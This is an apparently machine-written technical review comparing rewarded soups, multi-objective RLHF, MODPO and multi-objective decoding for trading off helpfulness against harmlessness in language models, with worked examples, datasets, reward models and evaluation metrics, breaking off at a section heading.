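# Merged weights, multi-objective RLHF and decoding-time mixing compared on helpfulness and harmlessness

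## The three methods, the test data and the scores

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model for more than one goal at a time. The goals are usually helpfulness (answering what the user asked) and harmlessness (not assisting with crime, self-injury and similar harms). Developers train for both late in the process, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, using human judgments about which of two responses is better. The goals conflict often enough that one fixed compromise does not suit everyone. For example, a homework tutor for children and an assistant for security engineers should handle the same question differently.

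Researchers have looked for ways to let someone choose a balance, say 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and get a model that behaves accordingly. Rewarded soups (RS) averages the parameters of models that were each trained for one goal. Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) trains a new model for every balance. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) leaves the single-goal models unchanged and mixes their predictions of the next token, which is the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step.

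One example in *Evolutionary Soups* shows how helpfulness and safety conflict. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) asked their system, which blends a helpfulness model with a safety model, "How do I hack an entire computer network?" With the blend set entirely to helpfulness, the system gave operational advice, which scored 0.91 on helpfulness and 0.18 on safety. Set entirely to safety, it gave a one-line refusal (0.30 and 0.79). At an even balance, it declined, noted that the activity is illegal and pointed to legitimate resources on network security (0.65 and 0.74). Higher is better on both scales, although the paper labels the safety score a cost. All three answers came from the blended system, but a purely helpful model and a purely harmless one would disagree in the same way.

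The middle answer scores 0.05 lower on safety than the bare refusal and 0.35 higher on helpfulness. A good balancing method produces answers like this one, while a poor method keeps switching between advice and refusal.

### Training an expert

Scores like these come from a reward model, a network that reads a request and a response and outputs one number for one objective. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same request x, in which a labeler preferred y⁺ to y⁻. For each pair the loss, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, write it out, is

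loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a gap in scores into a probability. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the model puts the chance of that human verdict at about 0.88 and the loss is small (0.13). If it trails by 2, the chance is 0.12 and the loss is large (2.13).

The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and two reward models trained on different data need not share a scale. This matters when their scores are added together. If helpfulness scores spread over ten points and harmlessness scores over two, a sum that weights them equally mostly reflects helpfulness. For this sort of reason, Kong and colleagues rescale every objective to run from 0 to 1 before they compute their utilities.

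The next step uses the reward model to change the language model. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned from good example responses, and looks for the model π that maximizes the average of

R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over requests x and the responses y that π itself writes. The subtracted part is the KL penalty; its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose training has made some response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46 reward points, and the response has to earn that much extra to be worth the move. Without the penalty, a model tends to drift toward odd text that happens to score well. The penalty also keeps all models that start from the same reference fairly close to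 one another, and both RS and MOD lean on that.

Most of the experiments do this maximization with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimum but trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. This is possible because the best π for a reward has a closed form, so the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) can replace the reward in the pairwise loss above.

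An expert is a model trained with one of these procedures for one objective. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, trained experts for helpfulness and for harmlessness from the same 7-billion-parameter reference model. On average, the helpfulness expert scored 1.91 on helpfulness and −1.15 on harmlessness, while the harmlessness expert scored −0.83 on helpfulness and 1.62 on harmlessness. So the conflict in the hacking example also appears in the average scores.

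The preference weights w = (w₁, w₂, …) set how much each objective should count. They are non-negative and sum to 1. With w = (1, 0) the user wants the first expert, and with w = (0, 1) the second. The methods differ in how they handle the weights in between.

### From single goals to a chosen balance

Rewarded soups comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. The formula is an average over parameters:

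θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here θ₁ stands for all the billions of numbers inside expert 1, and the method averages each number with its counterparts in the other experts. The procedure has three phases: training one expert per reward, all from a shared starting point; choosing the mixing proportions; and running the averaged network like any other model, with no extra computation per token.

Averaging the weights of two working networks may not produce a working network. The merging method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that on every objective, the merged model's score is at least the average of the experts' scores, taken in the same proportions as the merge. With the two experts just described, a half-and-half merge would have to reach at least 0.54 on helpfulness and about 0.24 on harmlessness. Rame and colleagues treat the property as a working hypothesis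 and test it by experiment. They consider it plausible because the experts share a starting point, and networks trained separately from scratch do not have the property.

Rame and colleagues allow the mixing proportions to differ from the user's preference weights, w. They describe two ways to set the proportions: copy w, or try several mixtures on validation prompts and keep the one that scores best for that user. By their own analysis, copying w can miss the best mixture. In the simplest case they analyze, each reward falls with the squared distance from its expert, at a rate η, and the best mixing proportion for an objective is proportional to its preference weight times its η. If the helpfulness score drops four times as steeply as the harmlessness score, a user who wants an even balance should get a merge of 80% helpfulness expert and 20% harmlessness expert, not 50/50. Shi and colleagues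 copy w when they run RS as a baseline.

MORLHF moves the averaging from the parameters to the rewards. For one w, it runs PPO on

w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

and ends with one model, which serves that w and no other. A different balance means another full training run. This is the most direct method of the three, since it optimizes the very sum the user asked for, and authors often treat it as the standard that cheaper methods try to match. It is also the expensive one. Covering two objectives in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs; covering three objectives at the same spacing takes 66. RS and MOD need two and three experts for the same coverage. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained MORLHF at only five balances of two objectives and spent 1,477 GPU hours on it, against 623 for the two experts of RS.

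MODPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the one-model-per-w design but replaces PPO with a version of DPO. For two objectives, take preference pairs labeled for objective 1 and a reward model R₂ for objective 2, and write Δ for how much more the model has raised y⁺ than y⁻ relative to the reference model, in log-probability. The loss is

loss = −log σ( (1/w₁) · [ β·Δ − w₂·( R₂(x, y⁺) − R₂(x, y⁻) ) ] )

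With w₁ = 1, the R₂ term vanishes and this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, the R₂ term acts as a margin that shifts how strongly the model should favor y⁺. Suppose labelers rated the hacking advice more helpful than the refusal by the equivalent of 1 reward point, and R₂, a safety reward, scores the advice 4 points below the refusal. At w = (0.5, 0.5), the loss reaches its minimum where β·Δ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. The trained model therefore favors the refusal, in line with the weighted sum of the two rewards, even though the advice is labeled the winner in the training pair. Zhou and colleagues prove that this loss and the MORLHF objective have the same optimum. In practice, the two methods can still produce different models, because PPO learns from fresh responses and MODPO from a fixed set of pairs.

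MOD, from Shi and colleagues, trains nothing beyond the experts. At each step of writing, every expert reads the request and the text so far and assigns a probability to every token s in the vocabulary. MOD then outputs the token that maximizes

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂ × …

which is the same as the token with the largest weighted sum of log-probabilities, w₁ log π₁(s) + w₂ log π₂(s) + …. The chosen token joins the text, all experts read the longer text, and the step repeats. Shi and colleagues derive the rule from the KL-penalized objective, so it is more than a convenient heuristic, though the derivation concerns whole responses and the token-by-token version approximates it.

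RS needs experts with the same architecture and starting parameters. MOD needs only a shared vocabulary, so that each token number stands for the same piece of text in every expert, and Shi and colleagues use it to combine 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one. However, MOD requires more computation during generation. By the count Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) give in *UniARM*, RS runs one merged model, while MOD runs one model per objective. Shi and colleagues reduce MOD's memory use by storing experts as low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices for a common base model, but each token still takes one pass per expert.

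| Method | Models to train | Requirement | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | one per objective | same architecture and starting parameters | one |
| MORLHF | one per w | a reward model for every objective | one |
| MODPO | one per w | preference pairs for one objective, reward models for the rest | one |
| MOD | one per objective | same vocabulary | one per objective |

Several of the comparisons also include a single prompt-conditioned model as a baseline, usually Rewards-in-Context. For this method, Yang and colleagues fine-tune one model on responses whose prompts state the reward scores. When they use the model, they write the desired scores into the prompt.

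### One token by hand

Suppose the model is about to answer the hacking request and can begin only with "comply", "refuse" or "help safely". Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same. The helpfulness expert assigns these three continuations the probabilities (0.60, 0.05, 0.35), and the harmlessness expert assigns them (0.05, 0.60, 0.35).

At w = (0.5, 0.5), MOD takes the square root of the product of the two experts' probabilities. This gives √(0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 0.173 for both "comply" and "refuse", and √(0.35 × 0.35) = 0.35 for "help safely". After dividing by their total, the probabilities are about (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), so MOD outputs "help safely". Neither expert alone would have done so, because both ranked it second.

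An ordinary average of the two distributions would be (0.325, 0.325, 0.35), nearly a three-way tie. Multiplying them instead lowers the score of any token to which one expert gives a very low probability, which favors continuations that are reasonably likely under both. The preference weights set how much each expert's probabilities count. Taking logarithms shows that "help safely" scores highest when w₁ is between about 0.22 and 0.78; above that range the output is "comply", and below it "refuse".

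With RS, one cannot calculate the merged model's probabilities from w and the six probabilities above, because RS averages the networks' weights, and the merged network then applies many layers of multiplication and non-linear functions before it produces any probability.

Changing an expert's parameters can change the merged model's output even when the expert's own output stays the same. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a × b. Expert 1 has the parameters (1, 3) and expert 2 has (3, 1), so both output 3. Their average is (2, 2), which outputs 4. If expert 1 instead has the parameters (−1, −3), it still outputs 3, but the average becomes (1, −1), which outputs −1.

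Shi and colleagues point out that real language models contain this structure. The attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix. Flipping the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so every output of the expert stays the same, but it ruins a merge with another model. MOD would not be affected. Two experts that start from the same parameters and are trained modestly will not normally differ by such a flip, which is much of the reason RS requires a shared start.

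RS can be described only approximately at the level of tokens. Rame and colleagues prove that if the experts' parameters are close together, the merged model's predictions are close to the average of the experts' predictions. The proof expands each expert's prediction around the merged parameters. To first order, the two experts deviate from the merged model's prediction in opposite directions, and these deviations cancel exactly when weighted by the mixing proportions. The remaining error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the experts. If the predictions are logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), the average is the MOD rule, so RS approximates MOD in a single pass. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods coincide when the experts differ only in a final linear layer.

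For the token above, RS should therefore give values near (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) when the experts have stayed close to the reference model. Experiments are needed to show how close it gets after real PPO training.

### The data and the reward models

Almost every comparison uses the same few datasets. One of them, HH-RLHF, released by Anthropic, consists of conversations with an assistant in which people marked the better of two responses. Yang and colleagues count 160,000 prompts with responses in it. The task built on this dataset, often called Helpful Assistant, pairs helpfulness with either harmlessness or humor, and sometimes uses all three.

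Safety tests use BeaverTails and its relative PKU-SafeRLHF. Zhou and colleagues use a subset of 10,000 examples with red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke a harmful response. Each pair of responses has two separate labels, one for the more helpful response and one for the more harmless. The helpfulness and harmlessness training sets therefore differ only in their labels, and a response that gives hacking advice can win a comparison in one set and lose the same comparison in the other. The two dataset names overlap in practice, and Shi and colleagues call their safety data BeaverTails-10K but download it as PKU-SafeRLHF-10K.

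Summarization is the third standard task. The posts come from Reddit, where "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) marks a writer's own summary, and the version with human comparisons is called Summarize from Feedback. Yang and colleagues report that it contains 14,900 posts with summaries. The objectives are how much people would like the summary and how faithful it is to the post. Neither objective concerns harm, so the task is of little use for assessing safety, but it can show whether a method's advantage depends on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

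Most authors download public reward models for these tasks instead of training their own. On HH-RLHF, Shi and colleagues score helpfulness and harmlessness with two models built on GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model with under a billion parameters, and humor with a small classifier that separates jokes from non-jokes. For summaries, they use a GPT-2 model that imitates human preferences and a detector of unfaithful summaries built on BART, another older language model. Rame and colleagues used the same pair a year earlier. The safety data come with two larger scorers, the Beaver-7B reward model for helpfulness and the Beaver-7B cost model for harm. The cost rises as a response becomes more harmful, so authors flip its sign and report the result as harmlessness.

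Rame and colleagues also ran an assistant experiment on HH-RLHF prompts, but it did not measure harmlessness. Its reward models came from the OpenAssistant project and all score whether an answer is adequate, though they differ in architecture and training. The experiment therefore shows how RS combines several reward models for quality, not how it trades helpfulness against harmlessness.

Reusing the same settings, prompts and reward models makes results easier to compare, but also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Shi and colleagues follow the PPO settings of Yang and colleagues and, like them, evaluate on 2,000 prompts from the test set. Two papers may agree on a ranking partly because both used the same small GPT-2 reward model to score responses. The reward model that scores the final responses is also usually the one used to train the experts with PPO. Distinguishing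 real improvement from overfitting to that one model requires a held-out reward model that none of the compared methods trained on.

Sample size also varies. Shi and colleagues drew 200 prompts for the safety task instead of 2,000, which makes the random error of an average about three times as large.

### The scores

To draw a method's curve, researchers vary w, often from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each value, they generate a response to every test prompt, score the responses with each reward model and average each model's scores. The average helpfulness and harmlessness scores are the coordinates of one point on the curve.

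One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point dominates. The balanced answer to the hacking request, at (0.65, 0.74), and the bare refusal, at (0.30, 0.79), are both on the front because each scores higher than the other on one objective. An answer at (0.60, 0.70) would not be on the front, because the balanced answer scores higher on both. In experiments, "the front" always means the best points found. Nobody knows the true front of a language model, so Rame and colleagues define theirs relative to a fixed training procedure.

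Readers can compare two fronts by eye when one lies wholly outside the other. When the fronts cross, researchers use hypervolume, the area that a front dominates, measured from a reference point in the low corner. For example, suppose a front has two points, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each point forms a rectangle of area 0.24 with the reference point, and the rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.09, so the hypervolume is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.39. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. A front scores well when it reaches far out and has points spread along its length.

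Kong and colleagues set the reference point at −0.1 on every objective. With that reference point, the same two points have a hypervolume of 0.56, so hypervolumes computed from different reference points are not comparable. Rame and colleagues instead report the area between the front and an ideal point above it, so lower is better in their paper.

Hypervolume takes no account of which w produced which point. Linear utility does. It is the weighted sum of the scores that a method obtained when the user asked for w:

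utility = w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + …

For someone with w = (0.5, 0.5), the balanced answer has a utility of 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.74 ≈ 0.70, while the hacking advice, which scores (0.91, 0.18), has a utility of 0.55. For someone with w = (0.9, 0.1), the hacking advice has the higher utility, at 0.84 compared with 0.66 for the balanced answer. Papers usually average the utility over the whole grid of w, and some, including Xie and colleagues, report this average as the mean inner product (MIP).

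Tchebyshev distance measures the worst weighted shortfall instead of the sum. Let r* hold the best attainable score on each objective separately. For a given w, the distance is the largest value of wᵢ · |scoreᵢ − rᵢ*| over the objectives. Lower is better, which makes Kong and colleagues' name for it, Tchebyshev utility, confusing. Suppose r* = (1, 1) and w = (0.5, 0.5), and a lopsided model scores (1.0, 0.0) while a moderate one scores (0.4, 0.4). The lopsided model has the higher linear utility, 0.5 to 0.4, but the moderate model has the better Tchebyshev distance, 0.3 to 0.5, because its largest shortfall is smaller.

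If there is also a model at (0.0, 1.0), the moderate model lies in a dent in the front. It cannot have the highest linear utility for any w, since one of the two extremes always reaches at least 0.5. Kong and colleagues include the Tchebyshev measure to credit such models. MORLHF and MOD both aim to maximize a weighted sum of rewards, so under this measure they are evaluated on something they do not try to optimize. Whether a model in the dent deserves credit depends on what the averages represent. A service that sent half its requests to each extreme model would average (0.5, 0.5) and beat the moderate model on both objectives, but half of its users would be talking to the model that scores zero on harmlessness.

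## Rewarded soups against multi-objective RLHF: the 2023 experiments

Rewarded soups takes its name from model soups, an earlier method that averages the weights of models trained on the same objective with different training settings. Rame and colleagues instead averaged models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards, and no one could be sure in advance that the averaged model would still write sensible text. They based the method on two hypotheses and compared it with MORLHF.

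### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is linear mode connectivity, the property that merging relies on. With λ₁, λ₂, … for the mixing proportions and R_k(θ) for the average score of model θ on reward k, it requires for every choice of proportions and every reward that

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + λ₂R_k(θ₂) + …

One merge that scores below the experts' weighted average on any one reward would refute the hypothesis. On a plot with one reward per axis, the right-hand side of the inequality traces the straight line between two experts. This is a low bar, because splitting requests between the two experts would reach any point on that line without merging.

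In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues check whether the RS curve lies above that line, a slightly weaker condition than the hypothesis. Suppose two experts score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their half-and-half merge scores (0.9, 0.3). The merge lies above the line but doesn't satisfy the hypothesis, which requires at least 0.5 on both rewards.

The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the set of all merges is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that it contains a merge for every combination of scores on the Pareto front. A model from the same training procedure whose scores no merge can match would refute it. Since the true front is unknown, Rame and colleagues compare RS with MORLHF models trained identically except for the reward. A MORLHF point clearly outside the RS curve counts against the hypothesis, while an RS curve that meets every MORLHF point is weaker evidence for it, because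 MORLHF can also fall short of the front.

### Five language tasks

All the language experiments started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, fine-tuned to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset. They then used PPO to train one expert per reward, with low-rank adapters. The KL coefficient was 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for everything else, so the summary experts could move further from their starting point. Outputs were 16 to 32 tokens long, about a sentence. The language experiments took about 4,000 GPU hours.

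For summaries, the two reward models are the GPT-2 preference model and the BART detector of unfaithful summaries described earlier. Rame and colleagues treat them as measures of completeness and faithfulness. Stack Exchange answers and movie reviews are both scored with a different pair, from the OpenAssistant project. One of these, *reward-model-deberta-v3-base*, was trained on comparisons of web-search answers and summaries and on synthetic instruction data, so movie reviews were well outside its training data.

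| Task | What the two reward models score | MORLHF runs between the experts | RS compared with MORLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news summaries | completeness, faithfulness | 9 | area above front 0.367 for RS, 0.340 for MORLHF |
| Reddit summaries | completeness, faithfulness | 9 | area above front 1.176 for RS, 1.186 for MORLHF |
| Stack Exchange answers | answer quality, by two graders | 1 | RS curve passes through the MORLHF point |
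| Movie reviews | answer quality, by the same two graders | 1 | RS curve passes through the MORLHF point |
| Assistant | answer quality, by two graders | 1 | RS curve passes through the MORLHF point |

Rame and colleagues report that the RS curve lies above the straight line on these tasks, as the first hypothesis predicts. The merges also produce readable text. For a Reuters story about vampire killings in Malawi, the completeness expert wrote that vigilante mobs had been killing suspected vampires and that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The faithfulness expert wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The merged models' summaries mostly lose detail as the faithfulness expert's share grows, which makes sense because a vague summary has less in it to get wrong. These summaries are not all consistent, and perhaps not all accurate, since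 mobs arrest the suspected vampires at a 70% share and the authorities arrest them at 90%.

To check general quality, Rame and colleagues measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly another language model predicts a text. The merged models' perplexity was between those of the two experts, so averaging did not damage their fluency.

The strength of the evidence on the second hypothesis depends on how many MORLHF runs each task has. For the two summary tasks, the comparison of how much training each method needs uses 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. RS and MORLHF agree by construction at the first and last, which are the experts, so only the other nine test the hypothesis. The other three tasks have one MORLHF run each, on the equal average of the two rewards. Agreement there doesn't show that the methods would also agree for a user who wants 80% of one reward and 20% of the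 other, because the RS curve could match MORLHF at equal weights and fall below it on either side.

On the summary tasks, the area above the front is 8% larger for RS than for MORLHF on Reuters and about 1% smaller on Reddit, where a smaller area is better for both tasks. The Reuters difference is 0.027, about 3% of the plotted region, which is 0.8 wide and 1.0 high. Rame and colleagues say that the two fronts have the same shape and that RS matches MORLHF. That is a fair description of the plot, but the Reuters result, taken at face value, contradicts the second hypothesis. The difference may be noise. Rame and colleagues repeated training runs with different random seeds for an image-captioning task but report no repeats for language.

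*Rewarded soups* also estimates how many runs MORLHF needs to catch up. For each possible user preference, the paper takes the best model available from each method, then averages the resulting utility over all preferences. RS with two training runs beats MORLHF until MORLHF has many more than two. RS surely needs fewer runs, but the size of its advantage depends on how the MORLHF runs are chosen. The paper averages over all possible subsets of the 11 weightings, and only one of the 55 possible pairs consists of the two experts. A developer with three runs would space out the weightings and do better than the average subset.

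### What the assistant task measured

Rame and colleagues describe the assistant task as giving helpful and harmless answers to potentially sensitive questions, but all the reward models they use for it score general answer quality.

The first reward model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, predicts which of several answers a person would judge better. HH-RLHF is one of its four training datasets, and its model card lists detecting toxic responses as a possible use. A harmful answer may therefore score lower, but the same score also falls when an answer is wrong or unclear. Moving along the RS curve trades a higher score on this model for a higher score on the second. Advice on hacking a network could score well on both or badly on both, and the plot would not separate its helpfulness from its harm.

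The outputs are also only 16 to 32 tokens long, which leaves little room to decline one thing and offer another, as a good answer to a risky request often must.

Rame and colleagues also trained four assistant experts on four OpenAssistant reward models and merged them in equal parts. They say the result confirms that rewarded soups can handle more than two rewards, though it provides no more evidence about safety than the two-reward test.

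### Why a shared starting point helps

We can picture each setting of a network's parameters as a location on a map, where the height of the ground is the network's error. Good models sit in low basins. Two networks trained from scratch usually end up in different basins, and the point halfway between them can lie on high ground. Fine-tuning moves a pretrained model only a short distance, so two models fine-tuned from the same start tend to stay in one basin, where the point halfway between them is also low.

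*lo-fi* (2022), a paper on distributed fine-tuning, traces the observation to Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained two networks on handwritten digits from a shared initialization and found they could interpolate the weights without raising the error. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names a shared pretrained start as the most important factor in merging large language models. It also bounds how badly an equal merge of two models can perform, and the bound tightens as the distance between the models shrinks.

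This property is harder to maintain in rewarded soups than in earlier kinds of averaging, because training each expert on a different reward moves its weights away from the others'. Longer training could move them too far apart. Rame and colleagues tested this by doubling the training time on Reuters summaries and on image captions. The rewarded soups fronts stayed good throughout, and they concluded that the method needs only a shared pretrained start.

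That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on text-classification tasks and found that they settled into a few basins rather than one. Models in different basins also generalized differently to new kinds of data. Reordering the neurons did not join the basins, so the separation was probably real. Rame and colleagues cite this work as a known failure in text classification. These experiments don't show whether a model trained to comply and a model trained to refuse would share a basin, but they seem more likely to be separated than two models trained to summarize.

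Even within connected regions, the straight line between two models may not be the best path. The 2022 paper *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* reports cases in which a curved path connects two fine-tuned models better than a straight one. RS searches only the straight line, so it would miss a better model on the curve. The second hypothesis would then be false even though the first still held.

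### Where merging falls short

Rame and colleagues report that RS does best against MORLHF when the rewards are similar. Their clearest evidence comes from image captioning, where the rewards are standard formulas that compare a machine's caption with human ones. When they paired two closely related formulas, BLEU4 and ROUGE, the RS front lay well above the MORLHF front. With BLEU1 and ROUGE, which are less alike, both methods left the same area of 0.140. Unlike the other formulas, METEOR lowered the other scores when used for training, and MORLHF did better when METEOR was the second reward.

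The same pattern appears in image generation, where one of the rewards concerns safety. RS beat MORLHF when both rewards measured how attractive an image was. When Rame and colleagues added a third reward, from a detector of unsafe images, MORLHF scored higher than RS. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so safety conflicted with quality. This is the paper's closest parallel to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The result comes from a diffusion model trained with a simpler procedure than PPO, so it does not transfer directly to chatbots, but it is still better evidence about conflicting goals than the assistant experiment.

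They offer two explanations. The first is that opposed rewards may drive the experts so far apart that linear mode connectivity fails. The second comes from a mathematical bound and applies even when connectivity holds.

In the paper's simplest case, each reward falls with the squared distance from its expert. The bound extends this case by letting the rate differ between parameters. Suppose the harmlessness score is ten times as sensitive to one parameter as the helpfulness score is. For a user who weights the two scores equally, that parameter should sit about 91% of the way toward the harmlessness expert's value. Another parameter may need the reverse. RS has to use the same proportion for all parameters, so neither of these gets its best value.

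Let M be the largest such ratio of sensitivities found in any parameter, in either direction. If each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the user weights the rewards equally, then:

- the straight line between the experts gives a utility of 0.5;
- the half-and-half merge gives 0.75, whatever M is;
- the best possible model gives at most about 0.78 when M = 2, and at most about 0.92 when M = 10.

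When M = 1, the merge is optimal. As M grows, the ceiling rises toward 1, the value for a model that fully satisfies both rewards. A merge can therefore score well above the straight line and still be far from the best model available. M is a maximum over all the parameters, so it is unlikely to be small in a real network. The bound gives the most that RS can lose, and the actual loss may be smaller, though Shi and colleagues later proved that merging can miss the optimum.

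A captioning experiment shows that RS can miss better trade-offs between rewards. When Rame and colleagues merged the experts with a MORLHF model trained on equally weighted rewards, the front improved, so the original merges had not reached the best available trade-offs. They acknowledge this as a limit on their second hypothesis. For strongly opposed rewards, they suggest running MORLHF on all of them first and training the experts from the resulting model, which would give up part of RS's savings in training compute.

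RS also beats MORLHF in some experiments, although a method that only approximates MORLHF should not outperform it. The Rewarded soups paper suggests that averaging may cancel some of the random variation between training runs. If so, some of RS's wins come from steadier models rather than better trade-offs, and a MORLHF baseline averaged over several runs might close the gap.

In the captioning task, the researchers also tried averaging the two experts' predictions instead of their weights. This scored better than rewarded soups, but they set the comparison aside as unfair because running both experts doubles the computation for each caption.

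## Logit mixing against both: the 2024 experiments

At NeurIPS 2024, Shi and colleagues presented multi-objective decoding (MOD), which applies the averaging of predictions to language models. They accept the extra computation because MOD has a guarantee that RS lacks. If the experts are perfect, mixing their probabilities gives exactly the model that a perfect MORLHF run would produce.

### From the KL penalty to the mixing rule

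The guarantee comes from the KL penalty, which gives the best possible expert for reward Rᵢ a known form:

pᵢ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( Rᵢ(x, y) / β ) / Zᵢ(x)

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, which its reward then raises or lowers. Zᵢ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β gives the rewards more weight. At β = 1, one extra reward point makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and at β = 0.2 about 148 times as likely.

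MORLHF trains on the weighted sum of the rewards, so its best possible model has the same form with that sum in place of Rᵢ:

p*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / β )

Here ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every response". Now raise each expert's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results:

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … ∝ π_ref^(w₁ + w₂ + …) · exp( (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / β )

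The weights sum to 1, so the exponent on π_ref is 1 and the two right-hand sides are the same. MOD doesn't need to compute rewards, because the experts' probabilities already contain that information.

We can check this on the hacking request. Suppose the only possible responses are advice, refusal and safe help, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. In that order, the helpfulness rewards are (2, 0, 1.5) and the harmlessness rewards are (0, 2, 1.5). The formula gives probabilities of about (0.57, 0.08, 0.35) for the helpfulness expert and (0.08, 0.57, 0.35) for the harmlessness expert. Their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, is about (0.27, 0.27, 0.45). Training directly on the average rewards, (1, 1, 1.5), has the same optimum.

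Logit mixing would fail without the penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses. Response A scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, and B scores the reverse. C scores 0.5 on both, and D scores 0 on both. With no penalty, the first expert always outputs A and the second always outputs B. A user who weights the objectives equally should get C, but if C and D swapped scores, the experts would not change. No method that uses only the experts, including RS, could therefore determine which of the two to output. With the penalty, each expert keeps some probability on C and D, and the ratio between them shows which has the higher reward.

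The derivation also requires the same β for every expert. If they differ, the exponent becomes w₁R₁/β₁ + w₂R₂/β₂, and the user gets a different balance from the one requested. With β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.2, equal preference weights act like weights of 67% and 33%. A developer who knows both values can correct for this by adjusting w.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The formulas above apply to whole responses. A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to compute all their probabilities, so MOD needs a shortcut.

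Shi and colleagues first look only for the single response with the highest product of probabilities, so they don't need Zᵢ(x). They prove that this response has the highest probability under the reference model, π_ref, among all responses with at least as much weighted reward. The product equals π_ref times a factor that rises with the weighted reward, so a response with a higher π_ref and at least as much reward would have a higher product and would have been chosen instead. The user can't set this minimum reward, which is the chosen response's own weighted reward.

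Finding the best whole response still takes too much computation, so MOD picks the best token at each step. This can go wrong when the experts' predictions match for the next token but differ for what follows it.

Suppose both experts open their answer with "Hacking" with probability 0.55 and with "Defending" with probability 0.45. After "Hacking", the helpfulness expert continues with instructions 98% of the time and with a warning 2% of the time, while the harmlessness expert does the reverse. After "Defending", both experts give the same advice on securing a network 90% of the time. At equal weights, the scores of the whole responses are:

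- "Hacking" plus instructions, or "Hacking" plus a warning: 0.55 × √(0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.08 each;
- "Defending" plus the security advice: 0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 0.41.

The last response is easily the best, but token-by-token MOD starts with "Hacking" because 0.55 is more than 0.45. It must then choose between two continuations, each very improbable under one expert.

The algorithm Shi and colleagues published can use beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once and would find the better answer here, but in their experiments they kept only one. They acknowledge that choosing token by token may hurt performance, and that MOD's output doesn't let them directly measure its KL divergence from the reference model.

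### Imperfect experts

Real experts are not optimal. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss for the whole-response version of MOD:

V* − V ≤ 2 · e^C · L

V is the penalized objective for the mixed model, in reward points divided by β, and V* is its best possible value. L is the largest gap in log-probability between an actual expert and the perfect one, over all possible responses. C is a cap on the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, actual or perfect. With C = 1, L = 0.1 and β = 0.2, V* − V is at most 0.54, which is 0.54 × 0.2, or about 0.11, reward points.

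Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep experts near the reference model, but that seems optimistic. Zhou and colleagues kept the trained models in their safety experiments at a KL divergence of about 15, measured in the opposite direction. If C were also 15, e^C would be about 3.3 million and the bound would be useless. L can also be large, because errors add up over a response. An error of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the experts approach perfection, but it doesn't show how well MOD works with the experts people actually have.

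Shi and colleagues trained three experts from Mistral-7B, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped the training early. They used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities. At equal weights, MOD averaged 59.5 over five quality scores, none of which concerns harm. RS averaged 57.8 and the best single expert 59.0. When they repeated the experiment with three alternatives to the KL penalty, MOD beat RS each time, but the best single expert beat MOD in two of the three cases.

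### Two counterexamples to merging

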